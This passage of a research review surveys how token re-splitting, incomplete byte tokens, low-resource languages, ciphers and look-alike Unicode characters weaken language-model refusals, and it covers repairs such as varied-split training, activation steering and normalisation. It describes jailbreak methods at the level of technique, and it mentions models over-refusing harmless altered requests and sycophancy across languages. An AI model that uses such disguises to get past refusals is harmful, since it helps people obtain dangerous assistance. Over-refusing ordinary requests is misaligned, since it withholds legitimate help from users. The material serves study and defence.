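The researchers compared the methods by fine-tuning a one-billion-parameter Llama model on word puzzles, such as which of four words ends in "o". The training set had 10,000 puzzles, and the varied methods used ten random token splits of each. The table gives accuracy on canonical text and the change, in percentage points, when they split the test questions into tokens at random.

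| Fine-tuning | α | Accuracy on canonical text | Change with random splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical only | 0 | 94.0% | −29.8 |
| StochasTok | 0.1 | 94.8% | −11.7 |
| StochasTok | 0.5 | 94.8% | −0.5 |
| Uniform-k | 0.1 | 93.8% | −4.8 |
| Uniform-k | 0.5 | 96.2% | −0.6 |

With enough variation in training, random splits did almost no harm, and accuracy on normal text didn't drop. The model's activations for different splits of the same word also moved closer together, especially in the deeper layers.

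The researchers then searched for the splits of each question that most hurt the model's performance. Accuracy fell to 6.1% for the model trained only on canonical text and to 69.6% for one trained with Uniform-k. The second model did much better, but it still lost about a quarter of its accuracy, even though random splits barely affected it. If refusals behave the same way, a test with random splits would greatly underestimate what a determined attacker could do.

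Steger and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified one-layer transformer, changing k tokens can move the output by at most C·√k, where C depends on the size of the model's weights. The bound applies regardless of how the model was trained, so the evidence that varied training helps comes from the experiments.

Fine-tuning on varied splits adds no compute when people use the model, but the extra tokens increase the compute needed for training. Using varied splits in pretraining has a clearer drawback. In a model with 50 million parameters, pretraining with α = 0.5 raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token, from 29.8 to 53.1 on normal text. Part of the increase occurs because the model also learns to predict non-canonical tokens, which leaves less probability for the canonical ones. Fine-tuning can avoid this by varying how the prompts are split and keeping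 the answers canonical.

Putting solved examples with varied splits in the prompt takes less compute than changing the weights. With five such examples, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model solved about 50% of the puzzles under the most damaging splits, compared with 18.8% when the examples used canonical splits.

Ghosh and Jyothi's results with training on varied splits were much weaker. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,116 English science questions, using up to 30 copies of each. In their best method, every ten copies included one with the canonical tokenization, one split into characters and eight in between. The lengths of those eight were spread evenly up to three times the original. They tested the model on science questions in all the languages in their study.

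| Training data | Canonical text | Random splits | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 78.3% | 71.8% | 8.5% |
| 30 canonical copies | 81.2% | 73.7% | 9.4% |
| 30 copies with varied splits | 81.8% | 74.8% | 8.6% |

Training on varied splits, which Ghosh and Jyothi call an effective mitigation, raised accuracy on random splits by 3.0 points. Training on 30 identical canonical copies raised it by 1.9 points, so most of the gain came from repetition. With varied training, the relative drop in accuracy from canonical to random splits was about the same as before fine-tuning. Varied splits mainly prevented the slightly larger drop that came with canonical training.

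The two studies may disagree because they trained their models differently. Ghosh and Jyothi used a learning rate one-fortieth of the one Steger and colleagues used and adapted only part of the attention layers, so their training probably changed the model less. Their model had also lost only 8.5% to begin with, which left less to repair. Word puzzles depend on the letters inside each token, so training on varied splits may help with those more than with science questions.

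Both studies scored only whether the model answered questions correctly, so it is unknown whether training on varied splits would help a model refuse harmful requests split in unusual ways. The LessWrong post suggests consistency training, which would teach a model to respond the same way however its prompt is split. This training would need to vary the splits of harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, or the model could learn to refuse any prompt with an unusual split.

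### Tokens that hold part of a character

These experiments all produced unfamiliar sequences by overriding the tokenizer. Ordinary typed text can also produce them, through tokens that hold only part of a character and need a neighbouring token to complete it. *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) counted 1,224 such incomplete tokens in Llama 3.1's vocabulary of about 128,000.

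An incomplete token can appear only beside tokens that complete its character, so a model sees it in few combinations. Jang and colleagues suspected such tokens would fail in new combinations. They built unusual but valid pairs of incomplete tokens that joined characters from different writing systems. To rule out under-training as the cause, they ranked the tokens in each vocabulary with Land and Bartolo's measures and discarded the less-trained half. They also matched each pair with two complete tokens trained about equally well.

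They used four different prompts to ask five models to repeat each phrase, and counted a failure only if the model got all four wrong. They then split the same phrases at character boundaries, which the tokenizer would never do, and ran the test again.

| Model | Incomplete pairs | Matched complete pairs | Incomplete pairs, re-split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 0% | 5% |
| EXAONE 3.0 7.8B | 77% | 20% | 50% |
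| Qwen2.5 32B | 33% | 0% | 12% |
| Mistral Nemo | 73% | 1% | 1% |
| Command R | 49% | 8% | 55% |

The incomplete pairs failed far more often than the complete ones in every model, even though their tokens were about equally well trained. Replacing the canonical split with one the tokenizer would never produce helped in every model except Command R, and the researchers couldn't identify why Command R differed. A token can therefore be well trained and still fail next to unfamiliar neighbours, and a search based on single embeddings would not detect this.

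Jang and colleagues tested only whether models could repeat these pairs, so their effect on refusals is unknown. A pair that joins two writing systems rarely means anything, so it couldn't easily replace the word that makes a request harmful. It would act more like noise if added to a readable request. Users can type these pairs into closed models too, since the tokenizer produces them from ordinary text. The researchers warn that an automated moderator might fail to act against an account whose username it couldn't copy correctly.

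Developers can prevent the problem before they train a model by forbidding merges that cross character boundaries or by removing incomplete tokens from the finished vocabulary. However, *Byte-level Tokenizers Unavoidably Enable LLMs to Generate Ill-formed UTF-8* proves that a byte-level tokenizer with fewer entries than there are Unicode characters must either leave some characters out or allow sequences that aren't valid text. Developers who want to cover every character therefore have to keep the single bytes, but they can still avoid longer tokens that join part of one character to another.

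## Languages and scripts with little safety data

A request in another language is ordinary text that any speaker of the language can type into a chatbot, unlike an unusual segmentation. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach found that translating harmful requests into low-resource languages, which have little text in typical training data, could bypass GPT-4's refusals. Deng and colleagues reported a similar pattern the same year and released MultiJail, a still-used set of 315 harmful prompts in English and nine other languages. Studies from 2026 disagree about how much the language of a request still affects refusals. Some find almost no difference in large commercial models, while others find that changing the language cuts refusal rates by half or more, mostly in small open models.

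### How a language becomes tokens

UTF-8 stores an unaccented Latin letter as one byte, a Greek, Cyrillic, Hebrew or Arabic letter as two, and a Khmer, Burmese, Sinhala, Amharic or Chinese character as three. A byte-level tokenizer therefore starts with 30 pieces for a ten-character Khmer word and 10 for a ten-letter English one. Merging usually reduces the English word to one or two tokens, but the Khmer word may remain split into single characters or parts of characters. Swahili uses the Latin alphabet and starts with as few bytes as English, but its words also tend to stay in short pieces if the tokenizer's training corpus contained little Swahili.

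A language that the tokenizer splits into short pieces may not contain any under-trained tokens, because those pieces occur in many kinds of text. All Khmer letters, basic Amharic letters and many accented Vietnamese letters start with the same byte, so a tokenizer uses the same token for that byte wherever it splits these letters into bytes. Swahili words break into pieces that also occur in English. The model has seen these tokens often, and only their order is unfamiliar. Under-trained tokens are more likely when the vocabulary has long tokens for a language that hardly appears in the training data. GPT-5's failure to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population" may be an example.

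Safety behaviour tends to be weaker in languages that need more tokens per word. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, tested six open models in 38 languages for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user regardless of the facts. For each prompt, they wrote one reply that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or refused, then checked which reply had the higher probability per token under the model. The agreeing reply had the higher probability 21% to 37% of the time in high-resource languages, and 35% to 57% of the time in five languages that are almost absent from instruction data, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese. The increase was about as large on dangerous topics as on harmless ones. In general-purpose models such as Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, sycophancy rose with the number of tokens per word.

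Shah and colleagues describe this as causal evidence that safety depends on the vocabulary, but they found only a correlation. Their best example is Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages, which was no more sycophantic in low-resource languages (19.5%) than in high-resource ones (20.5%). Its tokenizer handles Indian scripts efficiently, but its developers also trained it on more text in those languages, and either could explain the result. Another problem is that the researchers counted tokens between spaces. Khmer, Lao and Burmese don't put spaces between words, so the counts for those languages partly measure the length of phrases.

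A rise in this measure could also mean that a model understands the language less well, rather than that it has become more agreeable. A model that couldn't read either reply would pick the agreeing one about half the time, so losing understanding could move its rate from 25% towards 50%. It is harder to explain in this way why some models went above 70% on dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao.

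### Refusal rates in 23 languages

Aziz and colleagues measured refusal directly in three open models. They grouped 23 languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. High-resource languages make up more than 1% of it each, medium-resource languages 0.1% to 1%, and low-resource languages less than 0.1%. The low-resource group contains Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. The models received 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each language, mostly machine-translated from English. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each reply was a refusal.

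| Model | Harmful, high-resource | Harmful, medium-resource | Harmful, low-resource | Harmless, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% | 13.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% | 5.9% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% | 9.8% |

The models refused half as many harmful requests in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. They also refused more harmless requests, up from about 1%, so they were worse at telling the two apart. Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful requests and 5.4% of harmless ones in Amharic, compared with 43.5% and 39.8% in Yoruba.

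A language's share of the web is only a rough guide to how a particular model will behave in it. Llama refused 57.0% of harmful requests in Japanese, a high-resource language, but 76.6% in Hebrew, which has much less text online.

Human annotators checked 600 of the low-resource replies and agreed with the judge on 92.5%. The judge counted 32 replies as refusals that the annotators did not, and missed 13 that the annotators counted as refusals, so the true refusal rates in these languages are probably a little lower than the table shows.

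### Detecting harm without refusing

Aziz and colleagues used the harmfulness direction, the difference between a model's average activations for harmful and harmless prompts, to check whether the models recognised the harm in requests that they answered. They computed it from the ten high-resource languages only, then scored prompts in the other languages along it. To measure how well the scores separated the two kinds of prompt, they used

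AUC = P(a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one),

which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages and well above 0.5 in all of them, including several in which the model rarely refused.

However, the harmful requests did score lower in low-resource languages, and this can keep the model from refusing them. In the earlier two-dimensional example, harmful prompts scored 5.2 on average, harmless ones scored 0.2, and the model refused anything above 3. If translation lowers every score by 2.5, the averages become 2.7 and −2.3. They are as far apart as before, and a threshold of 0 would separate the two groups well. But the model still refuses only above 3, so it answers the average harmful request.

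The researchers then changed the activations to test whether the direction affects refusal or is only correlated with it. When they removed the direction from a model's middle layers, refusal of harmful requests in high-resource languages fell to almost zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models. When they added the direction, in amounts from zero to a fixed maximum, Qwen refused many more harmful requests in low-resource languages. Refusal in those languages peaked at a larger amount than in high-resource ones, as the lower scores would predict.

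The high AUC may overstate how well the models recognise harm. The harmless prompts come from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and do not closely match the harmful ones. A direction that responded to subjects such as weapons or hacking would separate the two sets well, even if it could not distinguish a dangerous question about weapons from an innocent one. Pairs of prompts that differ only in the dangerous phrase would be a harder test.

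### Whether one direction works in every language

Wang and colleagues reported in 2025 that a refusal direction computed in one safety-trained language works in others. Of their 14 languages, only Yoruba was clearly low-resource. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the study with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik on a single model, Qwen2.5-14B.

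| Language | Harmful requests not refused | After adding the English direction | Separation of harmful and harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | – | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% | 0.169 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% | 0.065 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% | 0.046 |

The last column shows a silhouette score, which is close to 1 when two groups form tight clusters that are far apart and close to 0 when they overlap. The English direction restored almost every refusal in Belarusian, which is closely related to Russian, but only about half in Tajik and Bashkir.

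Directions computed from Tajik and Bashkir worked much less well. Ivanova concludes that they don't reliably change refusal in any language, which seems slightly too strong, since removing the Tajik direction raised the share of harmful Belarusian requests the model didn't refuse from 25% to 72%. The Bashkir direction had little effect on English. However, it resembled the English direction more closely in later layers than in the layer used for the test, so the choice of layer may have hidden some of the similarity.

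The low silhouette scores can be consistent with the high AUCs that Aziz and colleagues found. The silhouette score uses every dimension of the activations, most of which have nothing to do with harm, while the AUC uses only one direction. Two groups can therefore overlap heavily overall and still separate along that direction. Recovery in Tajik and Bashkir might be incomplete because low-resource languages may need more of the English direction. Ivanova reports the effect of only one amount per language.

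### Repairing refusal across languages

If a model detects harm but its scores are too low to trigger a refusal, a developer could correct the scores without retraining the model. Aziz and colleagues propose computing ten scores for a request, based on the harmfulness directions of the ten high-resource languages. A logistic regression, a simple classifier, then combines the scores into one number, and a request counts as harmful if its number is above a threshold. They fitted the classifier to examples from high-resource languages plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language.

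When the classifier labels a request harmful, the method adds the harmfulness direction to the model's activations. Otherwise it removes the direction, which makes a needless refusal less likely. The amount added is

λ = Q₃(harmful) − Q₁(harmless),

where Q₃ is the score that a quarter of harmful high-resource prompts exceed, and Q₁ is the score that a quarter of harmless ones fall below. Since λ comes from high-resource languages alone, nobody has to tune it for each new language.

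The researchers judged the result by refusal selectivity, the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on harmless ones. A model that refuses everything or answers everything scores zero. They compared their method with two others that change activations. CAST adds a refusal vector when a request resembles known harmful ones, and AdaSteer adjusts the strength of its intervention for each request. The table shows average selectivity in percentage points across the six low-resource languages.

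| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 15.3 | 60.1 | 26.6 | 34.0 |
| New method, high-resource examples only | 38.6 | 75.6 | 19.0 | 44.4 |
| New method, plus 32 examples per class | 42.4 | 79.6 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| CAST, same examples | 15.4 | 63.0 | 22.5 | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer, same examples | 11.3 | 7.8 | 1.3 | 6.8 |

The new method clearly beats its rivals, but neither rival did better on average than no repair, so the comparison with unrepaired models is more useful. Compared with those models, refusal of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusal of harmless ones rose only from 9.9% to 12.7%. Selectivity, the gap between the two rates, rose from 34.0 to 54.5 points. The models' scores on a multilingual knowledge test barely changed, and replies took at most about 2% longer.

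Without examples in the target language, the repair made Llama less safe. In Khmer, for example, its refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 44.8% to 25.3%. The repair removes the harmfulness direction from every request that the classifier labels harmless, so a badly calibrated classifier can make the model answer harmful requests it would otherwise have refused. A developer would need to test the repair in each language before using it.

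About a third of harmful requests still got past the repaired models. In Gemma, the classifier had wrongly labelled 94% of these requests harmless, so a better threshold might help. In Qwen, it had labelled 68% of them correctly, but adding the direction didn't produce a refusal. This was clearest in Amharic, where the classifier caught 84% of harmful requests. There, 52% of all harmful requests were caught and still not refused, so failing to recognise harm is evidently not the only problem.

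The method also worked on IndoSafety, a set of harmful prompts that native speakers wrote or edited in formal and colloquial Indonesian and three regional languages. The refusal rate rose from 6% to 68% in Qwen, from 15% to 89% in Gemma and from 16% to 60% in Llama. These tests used only harmful prompts, so they didn't measure how often the repaired models refused harmless ones in the same languages.

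Other repairs change the model itself or add a second one. Some researchers train a model to respond consistently to the same request in different languages, or use its stronger preferences in English as a target for other languages. Others edit a small set of weights, or put a multilingual classifier in front of the model. Changing activations takes less data than most of these methods, but it requires access to the model's internals.

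### Smaller gaps in newer commercial models

Aziz and colleagues tested models from 2024 with at most nine billion parameters. Larger and newer models often do much better. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) repeated the MultiJail test on 13 models, most released in 2025 or later, and collected 81,900 responses. It compared the unsafe-output rate in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese with the rate in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese. A positive gap means the model was less safe in the first group.

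| Developer | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 −0.2; o4-mini −0.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 −0.3; Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.0 |
| Google | Gemma-2-9B +0.7; Gemini 3 Pro +2.8 |
| Meta | Llama 4 −1.1; Llama 3.1-8B +17.4 |
| Other developers | Qwen 3 −1.5; Kimi K2 −1.5; DeepSeek V3.2 −0.1; Mistral Large 3 +8.8; EXAONE 3.5-7.8B +9.4 |

Lee and colleagues write that the gap between the low-resource and high-resource groups is within one point of zero for all the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. That is true of five of the six, but Gemini 3 Pro has a gap of 2.8 points in their figures. The overall rates were 24.5% in the low-resource group and 22.2% in the high-resource group. The researchers report that this difference is not statistically significant, which is surprising for tens of thousands of responses and suggests that they didn't treat each response as a separate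 observation. The results for individual models are more informative, since a few models account for nearly all of the average gap.

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used the same benchmark and reached a similar conclusion. The study tested 16 closed models at up to four randomness settings each, for 61 configurations in total. Each configuration answered every MultiJail prompt ten times, producing 1.9 million responses overall. English was the least safe language for 22 configurations: all 16 Grok ones, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. Each model behaves similarly across settings, so a fairer count is 6 of 16 models. Grok gave unsafe replies to 22.0% of English prompts and 12.3% of Bengali ones, whereas GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese.

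Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok seemed safer in Bengali because it didn't understand the requests. They found signs of incomprehension in only 2.2% of its replies, and correcting for this changed the unsafe-output rates by less than one point. They don't know why Grok does worse in English. The prompts may work best in the language they were first written in, but a second benchmark, with different translations, also had 22 configurations that were least safe in English.

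### Why a prompt becomes harder to refuse

A plain unsafe-output rate can't show whether a failure comes from the model, the language or the individual prompt. Zhang and colleagues separated these with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of questions at the same time. Here, the models are the students and a safe reply is a correct answer. The probability of a safe reply is

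P(safe) = σ(α · [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]),

where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. On the model's side, θ is its general safety and δ an adjustment for how it does in this language. On the prompt's side, β is the prompt's difficulty in English, γ the difficulty that the language adds to every prompt, and τ the extra difficulty of this prompt in this language. The factor α measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero.

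Suppose α is 1, θ is 3 and β is 0. In English, the chance of a safe reply is σ(3), or about 95%. If another language adds 0.5 to the difficulty of every prompt and a further 1.5 to this one, the chance falls to σ(1), or about 73%. Most of that drop is specific to this prompt, so retraining the model on the language in general might not fix it.

Large values of τ were most common for physical crimes such as theft and for weapons, and less common for abstract subjects such as discrimination. Poor translation explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, though it produced some of the extreme values. In one prompt, a translator had changed hot-wiring a car to warming it up, which is harmless, so a model that answers helpfully hasn't failed. Native speakers who rated 945 of the translations found notable problems in 11%.

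The native speakers also looked at 30 prompts with perfect translations and extreme values of τ. They found a cultural mismatch in 12 of them, such as a reference to an American institution or a phrase that sounds less threatening in the other language. The sample is small and leaves most of the variation unexplained. The study's evidence against bad translation as the main cause of the language gap is stronger than its evidence for any other cause.

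### Large gaps in West African languages and Somali

MultiJail has only three low-resource languages, and each has tens of millions of speakers or more. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in four West African languages, including Igala, which has about two million speakers and almost no presence in language research. The test uses 14 harmful requests per language. Its measure, which Faruna calls refusal centroid drift, is the share of English refusals that a model loses in another language:

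RCD(L) = 1 − R_L / R_EN,

where R_L is the refusal rate in language L and R_EN the rate in English.

| Language | Refusal rate | Published drift | Drift from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | about 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Yoruba | about 55% | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Igbo | about 50% | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Hausa | about 40% | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Igala | about 35% | 0.55 | 0.61 |

The published values are simple differences between the two refusal rates, and they are slightly lower than the values the formula gives. Despite its name, the measure uses only the model's replies, so it doesn't show where refusals are located in the model's activations.

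The drop from English is too large to be chance, but other features of the test could have caused much of it. The English requests are blunt, while those in the other languages are framed with a story, folklore or a historical setting. A model might refuse less because of this framing rather than the language. The scoring also identifies refusals by English phrases such as "I cannot", so it can count a refusal in Yoruba as a harmful answer. With 14 requests, the true rate for Igala could be anywhere from about 16% to 61%, so the ranking of the four languages is unreliable.

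*SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) avoided several of these problems. It used the same 100 harmful requests in English and Somali, and Dahir, a native Somali speaker, checked the translations. Dahir tested four small open models and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label each reply as refusal, compliance or unclear. Unclear replies include those that were incoherent, off-topic or in the wrong language. The last column of the table comes from a separate test with 50 harmless Somali requests.

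| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Somali | Complied in Somali | Unclear in Somali | Helpful on harmless Somali requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 7% | 12% | 81% | 2% |
| Aya-23-8B | 83% | 5% | 4% | 91% | 2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96% | 25% | 4% | 71% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 60% | 10% | 30% | 32% |

Refusal rates fell by 40 to 93 percentage points, but all four models gave unclear replies to most of the requests they no longer refused. Aya complied with 17% of the harmful requests in English and only 4% in Somali, so by that measure it was safer in Somali. The test with harmless requests confirms that Aya, Llama and Qwen mostly can't hold a conversation in Somali.

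Gemma is the most worrying of the four, even though it had by far the highest refusal rate in Somali. Dahir reviewed all 30 Somali replies that counted as compliance and found only nine in coherent Somali, all from Gemma. Gemma was also the only model that often helped with harmless requests. The other three may become as risky as their developers improve their Somali, unless safety training keeps up.

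### Why the studies disagree

Differences between the models tested explain a large part of the disagreement. Llama-3.1-8B had a large gap in all three studies that measured its refusals or unsafe replies, even though the studies used different languages, prompts and judges. Llama 4 had no gap on MultiJail. It is far larger than Llama-3.1-8B and probably saw more multilingual data, so it isn't clear which change mattered. Size alone doesn't prevent a gap, since Mistral Large 3 has 675 billion parameters and a gap of almost nine points.

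The choice of languages matters nearly as much. In the study by Aziz and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B refused 86.2% of harmful requests in Swahili but only 54.9% in Burmese. Swahili is one of the three low-resource languages in MultiJail, where the same model had a gap of less than one point. A model could therefore do well on MultiJail and still fail often in Burmese, Igala or Somali. Nobody has yet published a large enough test to settle whether the newest commercial models fail often in such languages.

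Prompts refined in English can hide a weakness in another language. The main experiments in *ROK-FORTRESS* compare English with Korean, using elaborate prompts that red-teamers had refined against American models. The harm score was about 10 points lower in Korean, perhaps because translation lost details of wording that made the prompts effective. When Lee and colleagues reduced each prompt to a short, direct request, closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still complied less often in Korean, by an average of 4.5 points, but the five open models from other large developers complied more often, by 6.0 points.

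The studies also measured different things. Aziz and colleagues, Ivanova and Faruna measured refusals, while the two MultiJail studies measured unsafe replies. An incoherent answer lowers the refusal rate without raising the rate of unsafe replies. In Somali, the four models' average refusal rate fell by about 71 points, but their average rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by only about 2. Three of these models are the ones Aziz and colleagues used, so many of the missing refusals in Amharic or Khmer could also be unclear replies. That would help explain why adding the harmfulness direction to Qwen so often failed in Amharic, since a model that can barely write a language may be unable to produce a recognisable refusal in it.

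Judge models are less reliable outside English too. Lee and colleagues found that judge models usually agreed with human experts less on Korean replies than on English ones. Zhang and colleagues found almost perfect agreement between their judge and human raters in English, but clearly less in Bengali and Javanese. Those human ratings also depended partly on machine translation, because the raters used Google Translate for most of the languages they didn't speak.

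Zhang and colleagues also tried each prompt ten times and found that models were less consistent in low-resource languages than in English. A test that collects one reply per prompt could therefore miss requests that a model usually refuses but occasionally answers, and it would miss more of them in the languages where refusals are least consistent.

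## Code, encodings and unusual characters

A user can write an English request as program code or put it through an encoding that anyone who knows the rule can reverse. They can also replace some letters with characters that look the same but have different numbers in Unicode, the standard list of the world's characters. Tokenizers mostly turn all three forms into tokens that the model has seen many times, so under-trained embeddings explain little here. The main questions are whether the model can work out the meaning and whether it then refuses as it would if the request were in plain English.

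### What happens to the tokens

A typical tokenizer splits "The shop opens at nine." into six tokens, one for each word and one for the full stop. Storing the sentence in a variable adds a name, an equals sign and quotation marks, but each word is still a single token. All of these tokens are common, because pretraining data contains a lot of code. Only the context is different, since the sentence is now data for a program.

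An encoding breaks up the words, so if the user replaces each of the sentence's 23 characters with a two-digit number, the result takes at least 23 tokens, and often about twice as many because of the spaces between the numbers. Tokens for numbers are well trained, but the model can recover the sentence only if it has learned or been given the rule, or can infer it.

Look-alike characters are harder to notice. The Cyrillic letter "о" looks the same as the Latin "o", but a tokenizer that has an entry for "shop" won't have one for the mixed version. It splits the word into pieces such as "sh", the Cyrillic letter and "p". That letter is very common in Russian, so its token is well trained, but it almost never follows "sh". An invisible character in the middle of a word also prevents the tokenizer from using a single token for the word. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything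 Looks Safe*, swapped 21 letters for look-alikes, which roughly quadrupled the number of tokens per character.

### Why capability matters

As with re-split text, the share of harmful requests that a model answers depends on how many it decodes and how many of those it refuses. A weak model that decodes 5% of encoded requests and refuses none of them answers 5%. A better model that decodes 90% and refuses half of those answers 45%. A strong model that decodes all of them and refuses 98% answers 2%. The share answered can therefore rise and then fall as models improve, but it falls only if refusal improves enough to offset better decoding. The mismatched generalization hypothesis explains why refusal might improve more slowly.

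An older benchmark, *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), shows the rise. It contains 440 potentially unsafe requests, each rewritten in 20 ways, including four encodings. The table gives the share of requests that each model fulfilled.

| Model | Plain | Encoding A | Encoding B | Encoding C | Encoding D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 42% | 46% | 10% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16% | 1% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
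| Llama-3-70B | 35% | 3% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 67% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |

Mistral-7B fulfilled more unencoded requests than the other three models, but almost no encoded ones. Xie and colleagues counted nonsensical responses as refusals, so the weaker models' low figures on encoded requests mostly reflect a failure to decode them. GPT-4o, the most capable of the four, was the only model that encoding made less safe.

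Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, measured decoding by asking five models to recover encoded text without acting on it. With one common cipher, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recovered 99% of harmless texts exactly but only 64% of harmful instructions, while GPT-4o recovered 90% and 76%. Claude's failures on the harmful instructions look like refusals, because its wrong replies had little in common with the original text, whereas GPT-4o's were mostly close to the original. Refusing to decode is arguably overcautious, but it shows that Claude often recognised harm in encoded text. None of the models could read another simple cipher, which increased the number of tokens almost eightfold.

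Newer models lose much less accuracy when they have to decode a question. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) put science questions through 28 known jailbreaks, 19 of which use ciphers. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it could reason at length. Developers can therefore no longer count on an encoding to make a harmful answer useless. The questions were multiple-choice, so the results show how well models understand disguised text, not whether they refuse it.

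There is less evidence for the fall in exposure. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches a model the text of its safety rules and trains it to reason about them before answering. In one example, the o1 model decoded a request in its reasoning, identified it as a request for help avoiding the police, and refused. OpenAI reports that this training generalises well to unfamiliar situations. Decoding a request in writing turns it back into ordinary tokens, which the model's safety training is more likely to cover.

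Refusal also grew with model size in a test on program code, which the models did not need to decode. *Willing but Unable* (2026) tested three sizes of a code model on requests involving a common database attack. On longer programs, the 3-billion-parameter model refused 0% of the requests, the 7-billion one 73% and the 14-billion one 100%. On short snippets, the figures were 7%, 5% and 100%. The 7-billion model's refusals depended heavily on the format, so a test with only short snippets would have suggested that it hardly ever refused. Each set had at most 50 prompts, all about one kind of attack.

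### The same requests in plain and altered form

Zhang and colleagues tested how often four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters refused the same requests written in different forms. They used 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes from JailbreakBench, a public test set. One version of each request was plain. Another used look-alike letters after a sentence saying that the text was encoded. A third kept that sentence but left the text unchanged, to separate the effect of the sentence from that of the letters. Each table cell gives the refusal rate for harmful requests, then for harmless ones.

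| Model | Plain | Announcement only | Announcement and look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93% / 10% | 99% / 83% | 98% / 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93% / 11% | 92% / 12% | 88% / 33% |
| Tülu-3-8B | 96% / 16% | 98% / 46% | 93% / 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 37% / 1% | 60% / 12% | 91% / 64% |

In the last column, Llama no longer distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. It refused both equally often, so it looks like the safest model only if harmless requests are ignored. The announcement caused most of this problem, making Llama refuse 83% of harmless requests even when they were written in ordinary English. The announcement had little effect on Qwen, whose extra refusals came mostly from the look-alikes themselves.

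The judge also counted replies that only repeated the request or were irrelevant as refusals. Two other annotators checked a sample of the refusals, and one put 63% of them in this category while the other put 49%. High refusal rates on altered text therefore partly measure confusion, even though the four models could decode 88% to 98% of the look-alike text when asked.

A second alteration, stylised letters, is better evidence of a gap in safety training. Llama, Qwen and Tülu could all decode these letters perfectly, yet Tülu refused only 44% of the harmful requests and Llama only 59%, compared with more than 90% for both in plain text. Qwen still refused 86%. When the models did not refuse, some of their replies may have been useless rather than harmful. Zhang and colleagues report no unsafe-output rates because their judge for harmful answers wrongly flagged 61% to 70% of replies to plain,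 harmless requests.

Ordinary post-training carries over to look-alike characters to some extent. Tülu's developers released a version of the model after each training stage, so Zhang and colleagues could track its refusal selectivity, which is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on harmless ones. Between supervised fine-tuning and the final model, selectivity rose from 55 to 80 points in plain text and from 20 to 46 points with look-alikes, so the gap stayed at about 35 points.

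Specialised training can help more with some alterations than with others. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tested a new training method on five open models, using two encodings and a simple distortion of the spelling. Before this training, the models' unsafe-output rates were at most 1.5% with the encodings but as high as 9.0% with the distorted spelling, which is much easier to read. The training cut the average rate for distorted spelling from 3.5% to 0.1%. The rates for the encodings had little room to fall, probably because these models couldn't decode the text well enough to give a harmful answer.

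### Unicode normalisation

A developer can undo some alterations before the model reads the text by using Unicode normalisation, which replaces different ways of writing a character with a single one. *Data interference* (2025) explains the two kinds of equivalence that normalisation uses. Canonically equivalent sequences, such as "Å" as one character and "A" followed by a separate ring, should always look and behave the same. Compatible characters, such as the Gothic "𝔗" and the ordinary "T", share a meaning but look different. *Stringalign* (2026) shows that the four standard forms of normalisation treat these examples differently.

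| Form | Å becomes | 𝔗 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| NFC | one character | 𝔗 |
| NFD | A and a ring | 𝔗 |
| NFKC | one character | T |
| NFKD | A and a ring | T |

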